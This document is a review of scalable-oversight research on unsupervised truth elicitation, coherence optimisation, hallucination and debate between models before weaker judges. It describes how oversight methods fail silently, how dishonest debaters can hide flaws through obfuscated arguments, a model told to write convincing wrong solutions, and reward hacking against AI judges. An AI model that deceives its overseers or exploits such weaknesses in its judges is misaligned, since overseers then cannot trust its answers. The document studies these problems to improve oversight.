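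In one test, the researchers used real political statements and added nothing to them. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about factual correctness, the predictions of almost every method matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Only methods that combined many PCA probes avoided this. An 8-billion-parameter model may know too little to judge many of the claims, which would make their political leaning easier to find than their truth. But a model may also know too little to answer questions that people can't check.

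The second test changed the proportion of correct solutions in the training data. Oversight often involves looking for rare failures, so a developer can't assume that half of the examples are bad. CCS and PCA both did at least about as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, but considerably worse with only correct ones. In theory, both methods should struggle with unbalanced data. If every solution is wrong, then every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true, so subtracting the average state for each word should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. The researchers do not explain why the two unbalanced sets gave different results, and a developer without labels would not know which kind of set they had.

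The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with normative claims about politics, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as relative confidence on GSM8K:

½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, G is the set of scores for mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and politics. The result is close to 100% if the political claims all have middling scores, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If the two sets have the same average, 60% means the mathematics scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political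 ones. The methods' confidence about contested political claims nearly matched or exceeded their confidence about mathematics.

The measure also falls when a method gives the two kinds of claim different average scores, so low values can have more than one cause. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of true claims from false ones. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels form a coherent political position, so a method that searches for coherence can select them whether or not they are true.

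### Repairs and silent failures

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the internal states into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average, to remove salient features, such as Alice's opinion, that could otherwise dominate. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with a professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

They had more success with two ideas of their own, but neither was reliable. They combined many probes, hoping that some would track the truth even if the most salient feature did not, and they used correct labels from an easy task to exclude irrelevant features. The combinations of PCA probes that avoided political leaning failed on a different task, where the prompt was about whether comments were sexually explicit but toxicity was the more salient feature.

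The researchers could see all these failures because they had kept the correct answers, which a developer who needs unsupervised elicitation doesn't have. Suppose a developer wants to find cases where an AI system breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method might produce labels that track how formal the system's messages are, and those labels could still be consistent and easy to predict from one another. A model trained on them would apply them confidently and might give the same verdict every time. Strong results on GSM8K would make the developer more inclined to trust it.

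Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could stay hidden until it became catastrophic. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use. Even a method that passes these tests could fail on a salient feature that nobody thought to include.

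## Whether coherence across many questions tracks truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that coherence is a good guide to truth when it covers enough questions, despite the failures of methods that search for coherent labels. Local coherence is the fit among the claims in one text, and wide coherence is the fit among answers to many questions. A wrong solution to one mathematics problem may read well and contain no contradictions, yet fit badly with the solutions to related problems. A falsehood can be locally coherent with little support, but to be widely coherent it has to fit much more of what the model has learned.

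### Measuring wide coherence

Qiu and colleagues give a model a list of questions and define the coherence of a set of answers, a₁ to aₙ, as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ given a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Coherence is the sum of the log probabilities of the model's answers, each conditioned on its question and the answers to the previous ones. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability, the chance that all the answers occur together. Coherence is never above 0, and values closer to 0 mean more coherent answers. Mutual predictability is a similar measure that uses all the other answers instead of only the earlier ones.

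Suppose a model has to say when the bridge opened, when it turned 50 and how old it was in 1940. The guidebook's misprint has made 1873 the most common opening year on the web, but many pages about the anniversary use the right date. With invented probabilities, three possible sets of answers compare as follows:

| Opening year, fiftieth anniversary, age in 1940 | Probability of each answer alone | Probability of all three together | Coherence |
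|---|---|---|---|
| 1873, 1933, 57 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.10 | −3.32 |
| 1883, 1933, 57 (correct) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.40 | −1.32 |
| 1873, 1923, 67 (Anna's) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.30 | −1.74 |

Two other contradictory sets have a probability of 0.10 each. The first row contains the most plausible answer to every question, but it is the least coherent of the three because its answers conflict. After answering 1873, the model assigns 1933 a probability of only one third, and after both answers it assigns 57 a probability of one half. The correct set has the highest coherence, although the model assigns a lower probability to its opening year than to Anna's.

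With more questions, there are too many sets of answers to compare them all. Qiu and colleagues search with Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. A program repeatedly picks a question, discards its current answer and has the model answer it again, given all the other answers. After enough rounds, most of the sets this produces are highly coherent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the method works as the number of rounds grows without bound, but not that it works quickly. The proof also assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.

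### What the theorem guarantees

Without its minus sign, the coherence of a set of answers is also the number of bits needed to record them with the model's help. The correct answers about the bridge take 1.32 bits, and the contradictory set takes 3.32. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to stop a learner from memorising its examples, and Qiu and colleagues treat coherence as a penalty of this kind.

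Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, is about a learner that has some correctly labelled examples. The learner picks the set of answers that maximises accuracy on those examples minus a penalty for description length. That length depends on the learner's prior, the probabilities it starts with. According to the theorem, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process.

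They are careful about what this proves. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can still lose to other methods in typical cases, and they have not compared theirs with other kinds of penalty. The guarantee can also be very weak. A related result in the paper puts the minimum accuracy at

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of labelled examples, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and G is slightly more than twice the number of bits needed to record the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers to 100 questions take 100 bits and δ is 5%. The formula then promises nothing until the developer has more than about 410 labelled examples, and it takes about 41,000 to promise 90% accuracy. The mathematics gives a reason to start from a pretrained model, but no useful prediction of how accurate the answers will be.

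Developers turn to coherence mainly when they have no labelled examples. For that case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone should have the same effect as maximising accuracy with a penalty, because a pretrained model has already absorbed the evidence in its training data. The conjecture assumes that the number of new questions suits the amount of relevant training data. Their argument for it relies on two approximations that they do not prove, and they say that nothing else in the paper depends on it.

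### The charge of finding coherent falsehoods

Qiu and colleagues address the old objection that a false system of beliefs can be as coherent as a true one. They reply that their search begins with a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it accurate. Most false systems therefore contradict something the model has learned and score lower from the start. Stronger reasoning should expose conflicts that are harder to see. This resembles weak foundationalism, with the training data supplying the initial credibility.

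The reply holds only if the training data favour the truth. For Qiu and colleagues, this means the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. If it isn't, they say, the search may settle on a coherent falsehood.

A search for the most coherent answers can fail even when the condition is met. Suppose more of the anniversary pages had repeated the misprint, so that Anna's answers had a joint probability of 0.40 and the correct ones 0.30. The correct set would have a coherence of −1.74, above the average of −2.05 for sets drawn at random from the model, but the search would select Anna's set, which would have −1.32. The search succeeds only if the correct set is more coherent than every other set, and an overseer without the correct answers can't check whether it is.

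### Wide coherence as a lie detector

In one experiment, researchers told GPT-5 to write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to follow the mathematics, then scored both kinds.

The small model's direct score was the total log-probability it gave to the solutions, each read separately, and it favoured the wrong solutions. The second score subtracted that total from the coherence of the whole group. The difference, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the solutions are together than separately. This score favoured the honest solutions, so the small model's probabilities contained a sign of the deception that its direct score did not show.

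In Qiu and colleagues' explanation of the result, a deceptive argument must avoid true statements that would expose it, so it can look plausible alone but improbable beside solutions to related problems. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests how a weak judge might catch a much stronger generator. Qiu and colleagues plot the scores but do not report how often the method would pick the honest solution from a pair.

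The second score, mutual information, can also rank answers differently from coherence. In the original bridge example, the correct answers have the highest coherence, but Anna's have higher mutual information, 1.64 compared with 1.47. Her answers are less likely separately, so considering them together raises their likelihood more.

How the wrong solutions arose also matters. If a model invents a separate error for each problem, the errors are unlikely to agree. But a model with one mistaken belief would repeat it in all five solutions, which could then support one another as well as correct ones do. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would detect deception that arises naturally or through training.

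### Gains on school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues also used coherence to improve answers. They ran 40 rounds of a faster version of Gibbs sampling with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on sets of 100 GSM8K questions. In the best of four settings, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%.

The paper also reports a peak of 45.9%. This appears to be an average of the best round from each run, since the round at which the peak occurs has its own margin of error across runs. Nobody can pick those rounds without knowing the right answers. In a second set of runs, reported in an appendix, accuracy on 200 questions that the search never used rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40% by the final round. Choosing the best round for each run would have given 46% or 47%.

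The model does improve on new questions, but coherence may not explain all of the gain. Meta, which made the model, reports a GSM8K score of 44.4% with its own prompts, so the model could already do better than its starting score here. Some of the improvement may come from seeing worked answers in a suitable format, whether or not they are coherent, as with the randomly labelled examples that Shrivastava and colleagues tested. A control with equally well-formatted but unrelated answers would help to separate the effect of format from that of coherence.

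A third experiment tested which kind of prior makes coherence agree best with truthfulness. The researchers measured the coherence of eight models' answers to open research questions, using pretrained, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 as priors. As the priors grew larger, agreement improved most with the pretrained versions and least with the chat versions. But the researchers used each model's rating from users' votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, as the measure of truthfulness, and training on such votes made wrong answers more persuasive in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. The third experiment therefore shows that coherence can follow human preference, but not that it follows truth.

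### Too much coherence

A search that optimizes too hard for coherence can produce worse answers. In early runs on GSM8K, some searches got stuck on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original model without the accumulated context.

They saw a stranger effect when Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis came to include the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this case because the effect was especially clear, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. Still, the case shows that answers can become more alike in ways unrelated to correctness.

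Qiu and colleagues describe two causes of over-optimisation. One is a small mismatch between what is predictable under the prior and what people want. They expect this to do little harm to accuracy, but it could make the text unreadable or undo a trait that developers trained into the model. The other is too many new questions on a subject the model has learned little about, so that agreement among its own answers outweighs the evidence in its training data. This can reduce accuracy without limit. The remedies are to stop earlier, use fewer questions or sample more randomly. But to find the right setting, a developer has to measure accuracy or readability directly.

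### A false rule in the training data

Qiu and colleagues assert, but do not prove, that optimising plausibility across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. The hardest case for this claim is a misconception that runs consistently through the training data. Krestnikov (2026) created that case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

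Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Earlier studies compared the correct solution with just one wrong solution, which makes models look more truthful than they are. When a model can't predict which error will occur, it spreads probability over many wrong solutions, so the correct one can be more probable than any single wrong one even if an error is more likely overall.

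| Model size | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59% | 49% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54–57% | 49–51% |

The models mildly preferred the truth to random errors, but showed no preference for it over the coherent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Here the truth was preferred, by 56% to 44% in the 86-million model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models reject a false rule more strongly when its description is longer, because the effect disappeared with the better measure. That weakens one reason to think that pressure towards short descriptions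 will favour the truth.

These results do not refute the argument for wide coherence. The false rule had almost nothing else in the training data to conflict with, whereas a false rule of arithmetic in ordinary text would conflict with prices, measurements and engineering. Krestnikov shows that these models had no general preference for truth when a falsehood was equally common and equally consistent. Any advantage for truth has to come from a falsehood's conflicts with other things the model has learned, and a misconception about an obscure bridge may have few such conflicts.

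### The case that models need outside grounding

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) are much less hopeful in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They call transformers, the type of network behind most language models, "coherence engines". In their account, a transformer learns which words occur together and extends those patterns, but it lacks grounding, meaning contact with the things the words describe. Where the training data are thin, it detects a weak pattern but can't recognize that a fact is missing, so it fills the gap with something that fits. They regard even "I don't know" as a learned phrase, which the model produces when a prompt resembles those where it saw the phrase before.

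They conclude that reliable answers require an outside source of truth. Their evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), which checked a model's claims about subjects such as American rivers and philosophers against a structured database and blocked those that failed. No false answers got through, and the system scored 100% on a measure of how reliably it abstained. Fine-tuned models without the check scored at most 56.7%.

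This is good evidence that an outside check helps where a complete database exists. It is weaker evidence that no other method could work, because a filter that passes only what its database confirms will be as accurate as the database. The claim that models have no sign of their own ignorance is also too strong, since semantic entropy and probes detect many wrong answers without looking anything up. These signals may be statistical rather than self-knowledge, but an overseer can use them either way. Ackermann and Emanuilov's warning applies most strongly to self-consistent errors, which these detectors often miss.

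### Missing facts and rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to statistics and scoring. They show that any language model can be used to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements that the model rates above some probability threshold. If that test makes mistakes, the model will also generate errors, at roughly twice the test's error rate or more. The result holds for well-calibrated pretrained models, even if their training data contain no errors.

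Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of observations seen once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Coherence across many questions can't help here, because nothing else the model knows determines the date. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that patterns that recur throughout the data, such as grammar, do not produce these unavoidable errors.

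A model could still decline to answer, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always better. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. Answering then has an expected score of −1 for a model that is 80% sure and +0.5 for one that is 95% sure.

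OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that false answers are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, which contradicts Ackermann and Emanuilov. But this conclusion does not cover a model that is confident in a common falsehood it has learned. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training data as a separate cause and leave them out of their formal analysis. A penalty for wrong answers would not stop a model from answering 1873 if it were 95% sure.

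### Observations that would separate the three views

A useful experiment would compare misconceptions that people hold with the truth across a growing number of related questions, using verified answers instead of votes. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the truth's advantage should grow with the number of questions, even where the false answer is more common. Ackermann and Emanuilov's view gives no reason to expect this without an outside source. Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to repeat errors that are common in its data, but their theory does not predict whether related questions would expose them.

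Another test would train models with penalties for wrong answers and then give them unfamiliar kinds of question, without search or a database. Kalai and colleagues' account predicts that the models would abstain wherever their confidence is low, while Ackermann and Emanuilov's predicts that they would fail to abstain once the questions stopped resembling those used in training. Wide coherence has little bearing on this test, because it ranks sets of answers and provides no rule for when a model should abstain.

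On the second question, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species, with a prompt that allowed them to reply "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Such a large difference is hard to explain by a limit that all transformers share, and it suggests that training can teach a model to decline. However, Ackermann and Emanuilov think abstention depends on cues like the "NA" option in this prompt. Invented names are also unfamiliar to a model, unlike popular misconceptions, which it has read many times.

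## Debate between models before a weaker judge

A judge reading a coherent but false answer has to find the flaw alone. Debate gives that job to a second model, which earns a reward only if it persuades the judge that the first model is wrong. The judge then has to decide whether a particular flaw is real, which is often easier than finding one.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves. The game has four steps:

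1. Two debaters, which can be copies of one model, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. A judge, who may know little about the subject, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser equally.

In the original game, the debaters choose their answers and may agree, although many experiments assign them opposite sides. After training, a user can take the first answer and skip the debate.

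The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, false answers usually lose, and debaters learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives a simple illustration, in which two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which the judge might prefer because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side has no further reply, even if the judge already feels sure.

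Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from the theory of computation. Replace the judge with a fast program, H, that makes no mistakes. A debate with one answer and one objection can then settle any question of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, x is the answer, y is an objection, and 1 means that H sides with the answer. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough replies, perfect play can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks answers can settle the problems in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

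### Narrowing a long claim to one step

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can reduce a huge claim to a small one by having the debaters argue about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. In a small version, a debater claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are really 11. The claimant has to divide the count between the two halves of the range, and the challenger picks the half with the false count. They repeat this until one number is left:

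| Range in dispute | Claimed count | Claimant's division | True division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

The claimant now has to argue that 27 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 9. The judge has only checked some additions and one number. A range of a million numbers would have to be divided about 20 times instead of five.

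The claimant's figures add up in every row, so a judge looking for contradictions would find none. The claimant can keep them consistent only by placing the extra prime in a smaller and smaller range, until the range is small enough for the judge to check directly. If the claimant had given the true count of 11 and divided it correctly, the challenger would have had no false half to pick.

### Obfuscated arguments

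The challenger won because it could tell which half contained the false count. But in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which have a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate, even if both debaters know it exists.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using the product of two enormous primes. A dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Nine of these statements are true and one is false. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors.

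A challenger who picks a range at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking the one with the false statement. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. After three divisions, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the challenger's range still contains the false statement. The judge can't side with a challenger who just insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like the dishonest debater's arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

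*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier fix. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponentially long computation. Under the 2023 rules, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only the part in dispute.

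### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, the newer repair, no longer requires the challenger to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely its parts are to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover names a few subclaims that would together settle the question.
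3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its answer. In each later round it earns

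w × a × (z − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the disputed claim, and a is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value of z is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, according to answers drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities. In the last round, human judgment replaces those probabilities. The weight w grows from round to round, so a prover that has told the truth can recover its earlier losses when the estimator finally contradicts itself or a person.

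In the example of the large number, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then assigns each statement a probability of 0.9, and the claim that the number is prime a probability of 0. The prover can't identify the false statement either, and if it picks a true one and calls 0.9 too low, it gains only 0.1 × w. Obfuscation now puts the prover at a disadvantage, because the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong.

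Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. Second, for every prover there is an estimator that uses comparable effort and limits the prover's average reward to an amount proportional to how often the prover's answers are right, plus a small margin. The second guarantee holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments.

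An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A 1/4 chance of error in each favourable study can therefore make the conclusion certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 100 steps, one false step is enough, so a 1/100 chance of error in each step can have the same effect, and ρ is 100.

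An honest prover may therefore lose if its only argument is a long chain of steps in which every step matters. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish sound ones from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest. They corrected their definition of stability in a 2026 revision after finding an error in the main theorem.

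The guarantees also do not yet provide a training method. Each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about eight, so the prover can divide its arguments into only a few parts at a time. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. The results concern average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

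### Evidence that the judge has not seen

Debate is most likely to help when the judge lacks a piece of evidence that a debater can produce. If a challenger can show the town's record of the bridge opening in 1883, the judge can reject Anna's history without knowing anything about bridges. But the judge must be able to trust the record. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed isn't useful if no one can reveal the coin.

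In their own experiment, the hidden evidence was a picture of a handwritten digit. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network. With six random pixels, the judge recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest side did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The debaters could not falsify pixels, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

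Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can usually ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested both methods on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not, and debate did better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding the relevant passages.

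*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and was not consistently better than having the judge answer the question directly.

### What judges believed before the debate

A judge who gives the right verdict after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded what judges believed before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes.

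Each false statement fitted a wider false belief. One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. In the true one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft has good reason to choose the false statement.

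About half of the participants held the right general belief and half held the wrong one. Each chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to argue consistently with the general belief behind its side, so participants read two coherent accounts, one of them false. Another group questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement.

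| | Read a debate (92 people) | Questioned one adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate and consultancy each corrected about a fifth of the participants, but consultancy misled as many as it corrected. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, without making people more accurate. Debate helped most where the general belief was wrong, raising the share of right answers from 20.0% to 44.4%, though more than half still chose the false statement.

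The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so its gain of 16 points may be partly luck. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with others. The share of right answers rose from 48% to 59% across all three groups (324 people), with 58 people changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This is good evidence that debate helps, but a judge who picks the right one of two statements 59% of the time is still a poor source of training labels.

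Discussion after the debate made little difference. Combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate gave 62.5% accuracy, about what three independent judges would achieve if each were right 59% of the time. Confidence was more informative after a debate, since people who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

If a debate corrects a general belief, the correction should carry over to related statements. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judge another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the debated statement itself, but the sample of 89 was too small to rule out guessing.

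Debate affected model judges differently. With no belief assigned, five proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, so there was little room for debate to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

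Carro and colleagues created judges with mistaken beliefs by prompting models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results can't be compared directly with those for people, because a person with the wrong belief lacks a fact, whereas these models had probably learned it and were following an instruction to believe otherwise. The prompt also told them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict. The paper's title therefore draws a sharper contrast between people and models than the evidence supports.

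Discussion among judges favored right answers only in mixed panels. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, which also had different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues had already studied prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judges were people with mainstream or sceptical views, and models told to imitate such people. Debate did better than consultancy, and the models with personas were more accurate than either the people or the models without personas. Carro and colleagues report larger gains for people, though their participants also started from lower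 accuracy. People may also hold weaker opinions about exascale computers than about vaccines or the climate.

### When the judge lacks skill

A judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Elasky and colleagues tested this case with 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids. A generator wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, the same model in a different role, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge marked the answer right or wrong. The consultancy version had no critic, and the generator still defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

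The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the judge catches most of them and seldom calls a right answer wrong, so a judge can't get a high macro-F1 by passing every answer. The researchers also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer instead of summarising what the debaters said.

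| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
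| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three pairs improved clearly, but the changes in the last two could be due to chance. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic could name an input on which a program fails, or an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit. Like the last step of the debate about primes, such a counterexample gives the judge something small to check.

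Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In principle, a critic no better than the judge could still help if the two made different mistakes. The critics in these two pairs may have made the same mistakes as the judges, or the judges may have failed to use what the critics told them. The evidence comes from only five pairs, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

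Argument after the opening statements made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when they saw only those statements. A developer who wants labels for code could therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique. But in theory, debate should be most useful when a dispute narrows over many rounds, and these short debates hardly tested that.

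### Training against a critic

Labelling answers is easier than using the labels for training, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is like RLHF, except that a model gives the feedback. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and had no reference answers. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

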